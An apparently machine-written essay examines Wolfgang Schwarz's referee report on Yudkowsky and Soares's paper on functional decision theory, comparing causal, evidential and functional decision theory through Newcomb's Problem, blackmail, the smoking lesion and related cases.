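# Wolfgang Schwarz on how the functional decision theory paper treats academic decision theory

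## The paper, the referee report and the three decision theories

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Most decision theorists hold that she should choose the act with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. They disagree about which probabilities to use. According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should judge an act by what it would bring about. According to evidential decision theory (EDT), she should judge it by how good the world probably is, given that she performs it. The two theories give the same answer for most everyday choices, and philosophers have spent decades arguing about the cases where their answers differ.

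In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed a third theory, functional decision theory (FDT). Under FDT, an agent should choose the output of her decision procedure that would have the best results. They wrote the paper at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, outside academic philosophy, and submitted it to a philosophy journal, which rejected it. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who had refereed it for the journal, then published an edited version of his report on his blog as *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). Much of the report concerns scholarship: whether the paper presented CDT and EDT correctly, dealt with earlier work, and was clear enough to publish.

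### Newcomb's Problem

In 1960, the physicist William Newcomb devised the puzzle that divides the three theories. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, an agent faces a transparent box A, which holds $1,000, and an opaque box B, which holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor who has been right 99% of the time has already put the $1,000,000 in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. She has since gone away. Dollars stand for units of utility throughout the paper.

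An agent who follows EDT treats her own choice as evidence about what the predictor did. If she takes one box, the million is 99% likely to be there. If she takes both, it is 1% likely to be there. Her two totals are:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So she takes one box. (The public text of the paper gives the first total as $999,000 in its discussion of EDT. This is a slip, since the same sum comes out correctly as $990,000 when the authors turn to FDT.)

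An agent who follows CDT reasons that nothing she does now can change what is in box B. If *p* is the probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth *p* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever the value of *p*, so she takes both boxes. A competent predictor will have foreseen this, so she will probably get only $1,000.

These two agents can share all their beliefs about the boxes and the predictor and still differ, because they suppose their acts in different ways. Schwarz's lecture notes, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, explain the difference with Germany's wartime attempt to build nuclear weapons. If the attempt did succeed in 1944, we infer that something stopped Hitler from using the weapons, perhaps sabotage, because we know he never used one. In this kind of supposition, called indicative, we add a claim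 to our beliefs and adjust the rest to fit. If the attempt had succeeded, Hitler would probably have used the weapons, and the war might have gone the other way. In this kind, called subjunctive, we keep the world as it was up to the relevant time, change it just enough for the event to happen, and work out what would follow under the usual laws. EDT uses indicative supposition, on which one-boxing is a sign of a full box. CDT uses subjunctive supposition, on which the contents of the box stay as they are. The notes add that CDT has several formulations, which may not be equivalent.

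Neither side has won the argument. One-boxers point out that people who took one box nearly always left with a million. Two-boxers reply that those people were lucky that the predictor had filled box B. They ask the agent to imagine a friend who can see into the box and wants her to do well. Whether the box is full or empty, the friend will tell her to take both. The agent already knows what the advice would be, and it seems odd for her to ignore it.

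An FDT agent takes one box, for a reason that neither camp had given in quite this form. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. Neither calculator affects the other, but if both work, both will show 7336. A predictor who is right 99% of the time must have something like an accurate model of how the agent decides, so the prediction and the choice are results of the same computation. The agent therefore supposes that her decision procedure outputs "one box" and changes everything in her picture of the world that depends on that output, including the prediction. Her expected payoff is then $990,000, compared with $11,000 if she supposes the output is "both boxes".

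The totals match those for EDT, but FDT is closer to CDT in its method, since the supposition is subjunctive. FDT and EDT also recommend different choices if both boxes are transparent. In this version, the predictor fills box B if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing two full boxes. An EDT agent who sees the million takes both boxes, since she is certain of the contents and $1,001,000 is more than $1,000,000. An FDT agent takes only box B, because she reasons that if her procedure led her to take both boxes on seeing box B full, the box would probably be empty.

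A procedure's output for a given input is a mathematical fact, so when an FDT agent compares what would happen if her procedure had one output or another, at least one of her suppositions is mathematically false. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from such suppositions, and they call this the main drawback of FDT compared with CDT.

### The referee and his verdict

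Schwarz came to the paper as a decision theorist who already sided with CDT. According to the University of Edinburgh's profile *Wolfgang Schwarz*, he joined the university in January 2015 after many years as a postdoctoral researcher at the Australian National University, and decision theory is among his main subjects. In his blog post *Why would you do that?*, he calls himself "generally happy" with CDT and says that two-boxing is clearly right, though he worries about how exactly to spell the theory out. These sympathies are worth keeping in mind when he complains that the paper mistreats CDT, but they explain less of his complaint that it mistreats EDT, which he also rejects.

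This history of the submission comes from Schwarz, who does not name the journal. He recommended that the editors accept a resubmission with major revisions, but they rejected the paper because it still had serious problems after one round of revision. He describes their decision as understandable. He does not normally publish his referee reports, but made an exception because the authors are well known outside academia and he wanted to explain why their theory has trouble gaining traction among academic philosophers.

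Schwarz thinks a publishable paper should make a significant point, be clearly written, place itself correctly in the existing literature, and support its main claims with coherent arguments. He found that this paper met only the first standard, but thought a few more rounds of major revision would probably have made it publishable. He notes that the best philosophy journals accept fewer than 5% of submissions, and he denies that the editors rejected this one because its authors were outsiders. He thinks the main reason was that the presentation was "not nearly as clear and accurate as it could be". He was well placed to know why the editors rejected the paper, but he can speak with certainty only about his own recommendation.

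Schwarz also thinks that FDT is false, but he writes that failing to convince him was no ground for rejecting the paper, since published papers rarely convince him either. He disbelieves FDT largely because of cases such as blackmail. Suppose that someone threatens to ruin you unless you pay $1, and that you will never face such a threat again. If the blackmailer is reliable enough at predicting what her victims will do, an FDT agent refuses to pay, because people who would refuse seldom receive the threat. Schwarz calls this recommendation insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it. He concedes that this is not much of an objection, since neither he nor the authors can prove their judgement from neutral premises.

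In comments under the report in May 2020, Schwarz listed his claims separately: FDT is counterintuitive, the arguments for it do not persuade him, and the paper he read was formally underdeveloped and badly presented. Someone could agree with the last claim and still accept FDT. In October 2022 he gave another reason for the theory's poor reception, the "hubris" with which its supporters usually defend it. He offered this as an anecdotal remark about the wider debate.

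The published report has six numbered complaints. Schwarz objects that the paper confuses supposing that an agent performs an act with supposing that FDT recommends it, that it barely explains how to suppose a mathematical falsehood, and that it borrows a theorem which probably does not fit. He also objects that it claims FDT "outperforms" CDT and EDT without a neutral measure of performance, that it passes over earlier theories much like FDT, and that its criticisms of the two established theories are mostly unoriginal, superficial or wrong. He left out several smaller complaints about particular passages and notation.

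### The manuscript and the public version

The manuscript that Schwarz refereed is not public. Yudkowsky and Soares posted a version online that overlaps with it but is not identical. Schwarz quotes a sentence about what causal decision theorists ask us to imagine when they hold an agent's "decision function" fixed. That sentence appears word for word in section 6 of the online version, but another one he quotes does not.

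That other sentence matters because in it Yudkowsky and Soares try to say in which dilemmas FDT does better. In the manuscript, as Schwarz quotes it, they required that the agent have accurate beliefs and that the outcome depend only on her "actual and counterfactual behavior in the dilemma at hand". They called these reasonable constraints on a "fair" dilemma, and said that within them FDT does at least as well as CDT and EDT, and often better. In section 9 of the public version, they mention only "the agent's behavior in the dilemma at hand", and say that FDT "does appear to be superior" in all such cases. The public wording is more tentative, but the claim itself is stronger, since "superior" rules out a tie.

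Dropping the word "counterfactual" also makes the definition less explicit. With transparent boxes, an agent may be looking at an empty box because of what she would have done on seeing a full one. This case is plainly fair under the manuscript's wording. Under the public wording, it is fair only if "behavior" includes what the agent would do in circumstances that never arise. The authors must intend that reading, given how they use the case.

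Schwarz objected that "depends on" in the manuscript's sentence can mean several things. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often come out ahead. If it means subjunctive dependence, a defender of CDT will deny that Newcomb's Problem is fair, because the payoff also depends on the contents of a box that the agent cannot affect. The public version concedes part of this. Yudkowsky and Soares call their notion of fairness informal, and say that a general claim for FDT must wait until someone has formalised it. They also describe a game that punishes anyone who acts as a copy of the FDT agent would act. An FDT agent always loses this game, although nothing in it refers to her theory by name. The public text is therefore more careful here than the manuscript's sentence, but Schwarz's underlying question about whose notion of dependence the test should use applies to both.

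Schwarz pressed the objection again in *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), with a case he calls Newcomb's Revenge. There is again $1,000 in a transparent box, but now a demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she works out that you *would take both boxes* in the original problem. Everyone should take both boxes here. Those disposed to two-box in the original problem leave with $1,001,000, and those disposed to one-box leave with $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares had already set aside cases in which a mind reader rewards people for being two-boxers, because such cases punish an agent for what she would do in a different dilemma. The phrase "in the dilemma at hand" excludes them. Schwarz sees no reason to think his case less fair than the original, since the demon rewards a disposition in both. Yudkowsky and Soares have an answer to him, but it works only for someone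 who already accepts their restriction on what counts as fair.

Schwarz's published report does not accuse Yudkowsky and Soares by name of overlooking *dependency hypotheses* or *ratifiability*. Neither term appears in it, though both ideas are useful for testing the complaints about CDT. In the philosopher David Lewis's version of CDT, a dependency hypothesis is a complete hypothesis about how the things an agent cares about depend causally on her present acts. The report comes closest to this idea when it lists Lewis among the theorists whose formulations the paper neglects. An act is ratifiable if it still looks best once the agent supposes that she has decided on it. The report links to an earlier blog post, *Dicing with death*, in which Schwarz defends CDT with the related notion of a deliberation equilibrium, a state of decision or indecision that gives the agent no reason to move to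 another. He uses the term ratifiability in *Decision problems without equilibria*, where he assumes that friends of CDT should adopt it as a condition on rational choice.

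## Was causal decision theory described correctly?

One popular formulation of CDT defines an act's expected utility in terms of what would happen if the agent chose it. Schwarz attributes this formulation to Robert Stalnaker, Allan Gibbard and William Harper, Jordan Howard Sobel and James Joyce. His first complaint is that in much of the manuscript, Yudkowsky and Soares seemed to define expected utility for FDT in exactly the same way. The two theories would then agree about how to evaluate an act and disagree only about what would happen if the agent performed it.

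The public version still contains a definition of this kind. Yudkowsky and Soares adapt a formula from Gibbard and Harper and use it for EDT, CDT and FDT alike:

EU(a) = Σ P(a ↪ o) × U(o)

Here U(o) is the value of an outcome, and P(a ↪ o) is its probability in a hypothetical scenario where the agent performs act *a* after making her observations. They write that the three theories interpret the arrow in three different ways.

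### FDT as a kind of CDT

If that is the proposal, Schwarz thinks the paper should say openly that FDT is a special case of CDT. It could add that "causal" is a bad name for the family, since on the paper's view the arrow does not track causal dependence. He credits much the same point about the name to the philosopher John Collins.

Sobel fits this objection less well than the others on the list. As Schwarz explains in *Sobel's strictly causal decision theory*, Sobel used a special conditional. If something is not the case, "it would be the case if I did A" counts as true only if it would come about as a causal consequence of A. Suppose box B is empty. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that it would probably be full if the agent took only that box, but they agree that her act would not cause the money to be there. Sobel's conditional is therefore false, and FDT does not fit his definition. Schwarz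 thinks the restriction was a mistake anyway. If an agent cares only about doing A and gives it a value of 1, doing A should have an expected utility of 1. But if the restriction excludes some of the worlds that might result, the remaining probabilities add up to less than 1, so the expected utility is also less than 1. If it excludes none, Sobel's theory is the same as Stalnaker's.

Schwarz cares more about a missing argument. Suppose box B is empty, nothing the agent does can affect what is in it, and the predictor has been wrong before. In English, it is natural to say that if she took only that box, she would get nothing. FDT, read as a kind of CDT, requires that she would get a million dollars. The fact that one-boxers tend to get rich doesn't show that this English sentence is true, because it only concerns how agents fare over many trials.

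He allows that a highly reliable predictor can make another reading available, which philosophers call a backtracking reading. On this reading, we reason from the supposed act back to what must have come before it: if she were to take one box, the predictor would have foreseen this, so the million would be there. Schwarz credits the observation to Terry Horgan. The ordinary reading remains available and becomes much more natural as the predictor becomes less reliable.

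The public version contains the beginnings of an answer. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the hypothetical scenarios that an agent consults as tools for making decisions, like notes on scratch paper. Someone who takes that view need not care how English speakers use the word "would". But Yudkowsky and Soares don't hold this view consistently. They imagine Carl, who follows CDT, walking away from a perfect predictor with $1,000, and they say what "we know would have happened" if he had taken one box: box B would have been full. In brackets they add a different supposition, "if CDT were the predictably-one-box sort of decision theory". A causal decision theorist can agree that Carl would probably have found a full box if CDT had recommended one-boxing, but she denies that he would have found one if he had simply taken one box today.

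### Blackmail

The blackmail case shows that FDT cannot be a kind of CDT after all. In the public version, a blackmailer has information that would cost the agent $1,000,000 if it came out. She can run a program that will publish it unless the agent sends her $1,000, and she runs it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose that she makes this prediction wrongly 0.09% of the time. An FDT agent compares two outputs of her decision procedure:

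- Pay: the threat always comes, and she loses $1,000.
- Refuse: the threat comes 0.09% of the time, and she loses 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average.

So she refuses, even with the blackmail letter in her hand. (Yudkowsky and Soares add that she would pay if the chance of error were 0.011%. They must mean 0.11%, since at the smaller figure refusing costs only $110 on average.)

The general formula instead implies that the agent should pay. It evaluates refusing by scenarios in which she refuses *after receiving the letter*. The program is already running in all of them, so refusing costs $1,000,000 and paying costs $1,000. The two calculations disagree because FDT credits refusing with the outcomes of scenarios in which nobody threatens her and she has nothing to refuse. If the predictor is perfect, FDT evaluates refusing by those scenarios alone. Schwarz objects that FDT therefore cannot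 be a theory about what would happen if she refused, since it is trivially true that if she were to refuse, she would refuse.

*Confession of a causal decision theorist* states this requirement formally. It describes a family of theories, including EDT and CDT, in which an agent who supposes an act must give that act a probability of 1. When an FDT agent supposes that her procedure outputs "refuse", the probability that she will actually refuse anyone is 0.0009.

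Yudkowsky and Soares could avoid this problem by evaluating policies instead of acts, since an agent can have a policy of refusing blackmailers without ever meeting one. They say in a footnote that they prefer a version of FDT along these lines, but they set it aside because they think the difference doesn't matter for the paper's cases. They are right that it doesn't change what FDT recommends in those cases, but it does affect whether their general formula describes FDT.

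As a simple repair, Schwarz recommended dropping every claim about what would happen if the agent did A, and having her suppose instead that FDT outputs A in her decision problem. Parts of the manuscript already put the theory this way. The formal definition in the public version is also right on this point, though it conflicts with a formula a few pages earlier. Under that definition, a CDT agent intervenes on her act, while an FDT agent intervenes on the output of her decision procedure.

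The repair is easy, but once it is made, Yudkowsky and Soares can no longer say that they are giving a better answer to the causal decision theorist's question, because they are asking a different one. They then need to explain why someone choosing an act should care about the answer to their question.

### Lewis's version of CDT

Schwarz also complained that the paper criticised CDT while ignoring most of the detailed versions of it. David Lewis's version makes a good test. According to Lewis, the value of an act is

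U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

where each K is a dependency hypothesis, P(K) is the probability the agent gives it, and V(A and K) is how good things are if she does A and K is true. As Schwarz sets out in *IDT again*, two such hypotheses matter in Newcomb's Problem:

| | K1: box B is empty | K2: box B is full |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

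With *p* again standing for the probability that the box is full, the formula gives two-boxing the same $1,000 advantage as before:

U(both) − U(one) = (1 − *p*) × $1,000 + *p* × $1,000 = $1,000

The advantage does not depend on *p* because Lewis gives each column the same probability whichever act the agent is considering. EDT instead weights each column by its probability *given the act*.

### Does CDT consider impossible scenarios?

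Yudkowsky and Soares claim that a causal decision theorist who makes this comparison asks us to imagine something impossible. They write that if we change the act and keep the prediction, we are "holding fixed the behavior of the agent's decision function" while her body does something else. They compare this to imagining that a working calculator displays 3159 for 6288 + 1048, although the sum is still 7336.

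"Who says that?" Schwarz replies. He thinks that when we consider what would happen if you took one box, we consider a scenario in which your decision function outputs one-boxing. Lewis's formula supports him. In the top left cell of the table, the agent takes one box and finds it empty. K1 is a hypothesis about what she would get from each act, and it includes nothing about her decision function. The cell requires only that the predictor expected her to take both boxes and was wrong, which happens 1% of the time. Yudkowsky and Soares assume that if the prediction stays the same, the decision function must too, but that doesn't follow when the predictor is fallible.

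They could also support this point by appealing to their view that a decision function's output for a given input is a mathematical fact. If CDT outputs "two boxes" for Carl's beliefs and desires, it is mathematically impossible for the same function to output "one box" for the same beliefs and desires. Schwarz's reply can sound as if it describes this impossible scenario. To avoid that, he has to mean whatever decision function the agent has *in the scenario*, which may be a different function or may start from different beliefs. That is a natural reading, but it raises the question of why the agent would take one box at all.

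Schwarz later raised this question himself, in *Why would you do that?*. Suppose you have every reason to choose B. If you had chosen A, would you have had different motives, or would your brain have malfunctioned? His example is someone who is afraid of heights and decides not to walk to the edge of a cliff. If we imagine that she goes because she isn't afraid, going may look attractive, and the theory will wrongly recommend it. If we imagine that she goes despite her fear, she will probably turn round at once, feel disturbed and seek medical advice, which isn't the scenario we wanted to evaluate either. A commenter suggested assuming that people act for reasons that continue to motivate them. Schwarz asked how that would work for someone who had no reason at all to go.

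So CDT has a gap close to the one Yudkowsky and Soares described. But this doesn't mean CDT considers impossible scenarios, since people can have different motives and brains can malfunction. In Newcomb's Problem, the agent gets the same money whichever of these we imagine.

### Pearl's causal graphs

Yudkowsky and Soares's description of CDT makes more sense given the version they worked with, which uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal graphs. Pearl represents causal relations as arrows between variables. To suppose an act, we set its variable by hand, disregard the arrows that lead into it, and recalculate everything the act affects. In their graph of Newcomb's Problem, the agent's predisposition causes both her act and the prediction. If she is predisposed to take both boxes and we set her act to one-boxing, we cut the link between the two but leave the predisposition unchanged.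 This is close to what they accuse causal decision theorists of imagining. Schwarz thinks that even Pearl's theory plausibly avoids impossible propositions when it evaluates ordinary options. The graph supports his view, since something can override a predisposition without contradiction.

Schwarz writes that the paper ignored almost all the detailed formulations of CDT and mentioned only Pearl's, which he finds comparatively sketchy. This isn't true of the public version, which also cites Lewis, Joyce, Gibbard and Harper, and Brian Skyrms. But it cites Skyrms for a medical dilemma and a point about unwelcome information, and Joyce mainly for a theorem about preferences and his account of ratification. It never states Lewis's or Skyrms's formula, and all its CDT calculations use Pearl's graphs.

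Philosophers had used these graphs for decision theory before. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour argued in 1994 that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions, and Hitchcock extends their proposal in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*. Reuben Stern's *Interventionist decision theory* (2017) adapts Lewis's theory to work with causal models. Schwarz has doubts about the approach. In *Interventionist decision theory without interventions*, he discusses three problems with Meek and Glymour's proposal and suggests that fixing them leads back to roughly the theory Lewis and Skyrms had. After talking to Stern, he conceded that part of his own solution was not so easy.

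In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares defend their use of graphs as simple and easy to visualise. They say that they rely only on the independence relations the graphs encode, and that any version of CDT that respects those relations will agree with their conclusions. They are right about what CDT recommends, since Lewis's formula also leads to two-boxing once we assume that the act has no effect on the box. But they also make claims about what a CDT agent *imagines*, and the footnote doesn't support those. If we know only that the prediction is causally independent of the act, we don't know whether the agent's decision function stays fixed when we suppose a different act. To find out, we need to look at particular versions of CDT, as Schwarz asked Yudkowsky and Soares to do.

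### Perfect predictors and deterministic laws

Yudkowsky and Soares have a better case when the predictor is perfect. Carl says that if he had taken only box B, he would have left with nothing, so he imagines a perfect predictor making a mistake. Whether this is impossible depends on what "perfect" means. If it means only that the predictor never errs, Carl is imagining something that never happens, but so is anyone who considers an option they won't take. Yudkowsky and Soares sometimes write as if this made a mistake impossible. They say that CDT's hypotheticals contain impossibilities because CDT agents "always actually end up in worlds where the predictions were accurate". That shows that the predictor is never wrong, but not that she couldn't be wrong.

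If the story makes an error *logically* impossible, the top left cell of the table describes no possible scenario, and Lewis's formula has no obvious value for it. A causal decision theorist must then either explain how she can treat the act and the contents of the box as independent, or reject the problem as badly posed. In *Decision and Foreknowledge*, Gallow defends CDT in related cases, where agents know in advance how their choices will turn out, and argues that some of the apparent problems for CDT are really problems for our theories of subjunctive supposition.

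Deterministic laws raise a similar difficulty for every choice, because together with the distant past they entail what the agent will do. As Schwarz writes in *Decision-making under determinism*, the agent has no causal control over the laws or the past, but we can't hold both fixed and suppose that she acts differently. According to McNamara, in *Causal Decision Theory, Context, and Determinism*, the standard theory of counterfactuals implies that if she acted differently, the laws would be violated or the distant past would have been different, and several philosophers have used this to construct counterexamples to CDT.

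Two of the best known come from Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT. Schwarz discussed them in *Fixing the Past and the Laws (EDC, ch.5)*, a 2021 post about Ahmed's book. Suppose you have strong evidence that a deterministic system S is the true system of laws, and you must raise or lower your hand. DL is the hypothesis that the state of the world 10,000 years ago, together with S, entails that you will lower it.

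In the case called Past, you like raising your hand, but you strongly want DL to be true. Ahmed thinks you should obviously lower your hand. CDT appears to recommend raising it, because nothing you do now can affect the world 10,000 years ago.

In Laws, you affirm S by raising your hand and deny it by lowering your hand, and you want to affirm truths and deny falsehoods:

| | DL is true | DL is false |
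|---|---|---|
| Raise (affirm S) | You certainly affirm a falsehood | You probably affirm a truth |
| Lower (deny S) | You probably deny a truth | You certainly deny a falsehood |

If DL is true and you raise your hand anyway, S must be false, which explains the top left cell. Lowering your hand is better in both columns, so CDT seems to recommend denying a theory that you have strong reason to believe.

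The case Past doesn't worry Schwarz much. He thinks it looks like Newcomb's Problem, with DL in the role of the prediction, and that raising your hand is, if anything, the better choice. *Causal Decision Theory is false* presents a case of this kind as a choice between two bets, where CDT recommends the one the agent is certain to lose. In reply to a similar version, Schwarz says that if somebody settles the bets by watching your hand, the payoff depends on your act, and CDT also recommends lowering your hand.

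He does share Ahmed's judgement about Laws, and he considers three ways to respond. The first is Cian Dorr's view that the past would have been different if you had acted differently. With this view, CDT gives Ahmed's answer in both cases, but in Past it recommends an act that does no good. The second, which Schwarz suggested in an earlier post, is that causal decision theorists could use impossible worlds. Timothy Luke Williamson and Alexander Sandgren develop this idea in *Law-Abiding Causal Decision Theory* (2021), along with an alternative that changes how we describe the laws. The third, which Schwarz now prefers, is that CDT gives no verdict. He is tempted to say that there is no fact about what you should do in either case, because subjunctive supposition is undefined for the propositions involved.

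*Decision-making under determinism* shows why someone might turn to impossible scenarios, and why they are awkward. Suppose you have strong evidence for some laws L and for a hypothesis P about the early universe, which together entail that you will lower your arm. Lowering it signals that you accept both L and P, and raising it signals that you reject their conjunction. Surely you should lower it. But if we suppose that you raise it, L and P can't both be true, so your rejection would be correct. The same is true if the supposition is indicative, so EDT has this problem too. Schwarz considered treating "L and P" as a fixed state in which raising your arm sends a false signal. This gives the right advice, but if the outcome includes L, P and the raised arm, it is contradictory, and he didn't see how to assign it a value.

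Gallow has since tried to respect both the intuition that the laws would have been the same and the intuition that the past would have been the same, while denying that we may infer that *both* would have been the same. Schwarz raises eleven objections to this account in *Gallow on causal counterfactuals without miracles and backtracking*. One is that it tells an agent to bet on the laws and to bet on the past, but leaves it unclear whether she should accept a single bet that combines them.

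These debates support Yudkowsky and Soares more than Schwarz's "Who says that?" suggests, since he had once proposed impossible worlds for CDT himself. But in that proposal the act conflicts with the past and the laws, and the agent's decision function plays no role. The proposal is also meant for cases where the payoff depends on the laws or on a very detailed fact about the past, whereas in Newcomb's Problem it depends on whether there is money in a box. An agent could take one box and find it empty, even if this would require a slightly different past or a small violation of the laws. FDT, by contrast, needs mathematically false suppositions even in ordinary cases.

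Schwarz currently thinks that Past looks like Newcomb's Problem, and also that CDT may have no verdict about Past. The predictor in Newcomb's Problem could calculate the agent's choice from the laws and a complete description of the world 10,000 years ago, and her prediction would then carry the same information as a hypothesis like DL. If CDT gives no verdict when the agent cares about DL, Schwarz has to explain why it gives one when the agent cares about the box that this predictor filled. A causal decision theorist can reasonably answer that the contents of a box are an ordinary local fact, which we can hold fixed without fixing every detail of the distant past. But this answer relies on an account of subjunctive supposition that Schwarz admits he doesn't know how to spell out.

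## Are both established theories known to fail?

Schwarz's sixth complaint is also that the paper takes its rivals' failures for granted. Yudkowsky and Soares describe some cases where they say EDT goes wrong and others where they say CDT does, and they offer FDT as the theory that gets them all right. Schwarz replies that each theory's defenders don't accept the cases against it. He knows of no case where he would agree that CDT, "properly spelled out", gives a problematic verdict, and he suspects that Arif Ahmed would say the same about EDT.

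The public version is more careful here than the complaint suggests. It acknowledges in its first sentence that there is "substantial disagreement" about which theory is better, and it measures failure by the average utility that agents achieve, a standard many defenders of CDT reject. The abstract of a companion paper on FDT, *Cheating Death in Damascus*, makes the stronger claim that both theories face "fatal counterexamples".

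### The smoking lesion

The best-known case against EDT is the smoking lesion. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent knows that smoking is correlated with a fatal lung cancer only because a lesion causes both. People with the lesion love smoking, and 99% of them develop the cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. She values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1,000,000. A CDT agent smokes, because smoking doesn't give her the lesion. EDT appears to imply that she should refrain. If all smokers have the lesion and no abstainers do, EDT's sums for refraining and smoking are the same as those for one-boxing and two-boxing. Almost everyone thinks refraining is a mistake, since it deprives her of a pleasure and does nothing for her health.

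Defenders of EDT usually answer with the "tickle defence". Presumably the lesion makes people smoke by making them want to. An agent who notices the desire has already had the bad news, and acting on it tells her nothing more. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, sets out a general version by Ellery Eells, who held that a common cause can affect a rational agent's act only through her beliefs and desires. If T is a full description of these, then

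P(smoke | T and lesion) = P(smoke | T and no lesion)

Once the agent knows T, the lesion makes no difference to the probability that she smokes. Her smoking therefore makes no difference to the probability of the lesion, so under EDT she should smoke.

Richard Jeffrey defended EDT by requiring acts to be ratifiable. As Khan explains, Jeffrey's agent compares the news value she expects each act to have *after* she has made her decision. Suppose that in Newcomb's Problem the predictor foresaw the agent's decision, but her hand might still slip. If she has decided on one box, box B is 99% likely to be full whatever her hand does, so taking one box is worth $990,000 and taking both is worth $991,000. If she has decided on both, the figures are $10,000 and $11,000. Only two-boxing is ratifiable, so this version of EDT agrees with CDT.

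In his report, Schwarz says that Ahmed and Huw Price have "convincingly argued" that a real case like the smoking lesion would have to be highly unusual. But in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)*, a 2021 post on Ahmed's book, he doubts that the tickle defence works. The defence assumes that a rational agent knows what she desires, and he sees no good reason to believe that. Decision theory requires her to choose the act that is best by her actual beliefs and desires, which she could do without knowing what they are.

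He then makes the point with an invented case. You believe that a gene causes cancer and, separately, a desire to smoke so strong that people who have it would rather smoke and get cancer than do neither. You don't have the gene, but you don't know that. You slightly prefer smoking to not smoking, and strongly prefer to avoid cancer. You think everyone with the gene ends up smoking, so not smoking would be excellent news, because it would mean you don't have the gene. EDT therefore tells you not to smoke. Schwarz isn't fully convinced that the case is coherent, but he thinks that if it is, it's a problem for EDT, however unusual the case. By that standard, the defence he credits to Ahmed and Price in the report isn't enough to clear EDT.

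The public version of the paper is more favorable to EDT than the complaint suggests. It cites both Eells and Jeffrey. Yudkowsky and Soares call the smoking lesion problem "badly confused" and agree with Eells that it requires an agent who doesn't know her own desires. They add that if she lived among other EDT agents, none of them would smoke and there would be no correlation, so the problem also requires that she live among people who decide differently from her and that she not know this. They recommend that philosophers abandon the problem, so they should have dropped the abstract's claim that doing better than EDT on it is a benefit of FDT, and an early section's use of it as independent evidence that EDT is irrational.

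### Acts with probability zero

Yudkowsky and Soares base their case against EDT on other examples. In the simplest, an EDT agent called Eve can take $1 or $100 and is certain that she will take $1. They write that she "literally cannot imagine taking $100", so she takes $1.

Schwarz couldn't see why EDT would require this. He guessed the argument was that the expected utility of an act with probability zero is undefined, and that any number is greater than an undefined value. He rejected both claims.

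The first step relies on the usual formula for conditional probability:

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

If P(B) is zero, the formula gives no answer. Alan Hájek argues in *What Conditional Probability Could Not Be* (2003) that it is therefore inadequate as an analysis of conditional probability, since genuine possibilities can have probability zero. For example, if we pick a number at random between 0 and 1, the probability of getting exactly ½ is zero, but given that we get ½, the number is surely less than ¾. According to Easwaran, in *Conditional Probabilities*, some philosophers respond by treating conditional probability as basic and the formula as at best true of it.

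Others think the formula should stand, so the first step is controversial but hardly a blunder. Myrvold (2013), in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, concludes that probabilities conditional on zero-probability propositions are mostly more trouble than they are worth. Schwarz wrote in *Realistic Newcomb Problems (EDC, ch.4)* that once you are certain you will smoke, the evidential expected utility of not smoking "has become undefined".

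His guess about the second step doesn't fit the public version. Yudkowsky and Soares stipulate, just below their formula for EDT, that an act with probability zero "is not considered", so they never compare a number with an undefined value. Eve has only one act left to choose. This avoids Schwarz's objection, but the stipulation is their own, and a defender of EDT has no obvious reason to accept it. The defender could say that EDT gives no advice to someone who is already certain what she will do.

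*Functional Decision Theory* credits Wolfgang Spohn's *Where Luce and Krantz Do Really Generalize Savage's Decision Model* (1977) with the observation that extreme beliefs can make Eve do anything. Spohn himself concluded that a decision model should assign no probabilities to the agent's own acts. That would be a problem for EDT, which has to condition on those acts, but it doesn't support the rule that Eve must do whatever she expects to do.

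### Cosmic rays and termites

Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate the reply that nobody is ever completely certain what they will do. In their Cosmic Ray problem, Eve again chooses between $1 and $100, but there is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will reverse her choice. If she learns that it has, she must pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up. Suppose she believes that she almost always takes the $1. Given that belief, she would take the $100 only if a ray hit her, so taking it would leave her $900 worse off. She therefore takes the $1, and her belief turns out to be correct.

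Ahmed's defence of EDT suggests an answer. Bas van Fraassen proposed a version of the smoking lesion in which the gene affects whether people carry out an intention to smoke. In his post on realistic cases, Schwarz reports Ahmed's reply that the agent is really choosing whether to *try* to smoke, and that trying is no evidence of the gene. He thinks this seems right. Eve can reason the same way, because the ray comes between her decision and her act. Deciding to take $100 is no evidence of a ray, and it will almost certainly get her $100. Yudkowsky and Soares don't consider this reply. The reply fails if Eve is certain that she won't even decide on $100, but then the problem is again about acts with probability zero.

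The XOR Blackmail problem, which Soares and Benja Fallenstein published in 2015, is harder for EDT. An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. A predictor who is always honest finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how the agent would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. She sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true:

- The house has no termites, and the agent will pay.
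- The house has termites, and the agent won't pay.

Once Eve has received the letter, paying means that there are no termites and she loses $1,000, while refusing means that there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. So she pays. But paying doesn't affect whether her house has termites. Suppose that one house in ten has them. Someone who would pay gets the letter whenever her house is sound, which costs her $900 on average. Someone who would refuse never pays, and her house is no more likely to have termites.

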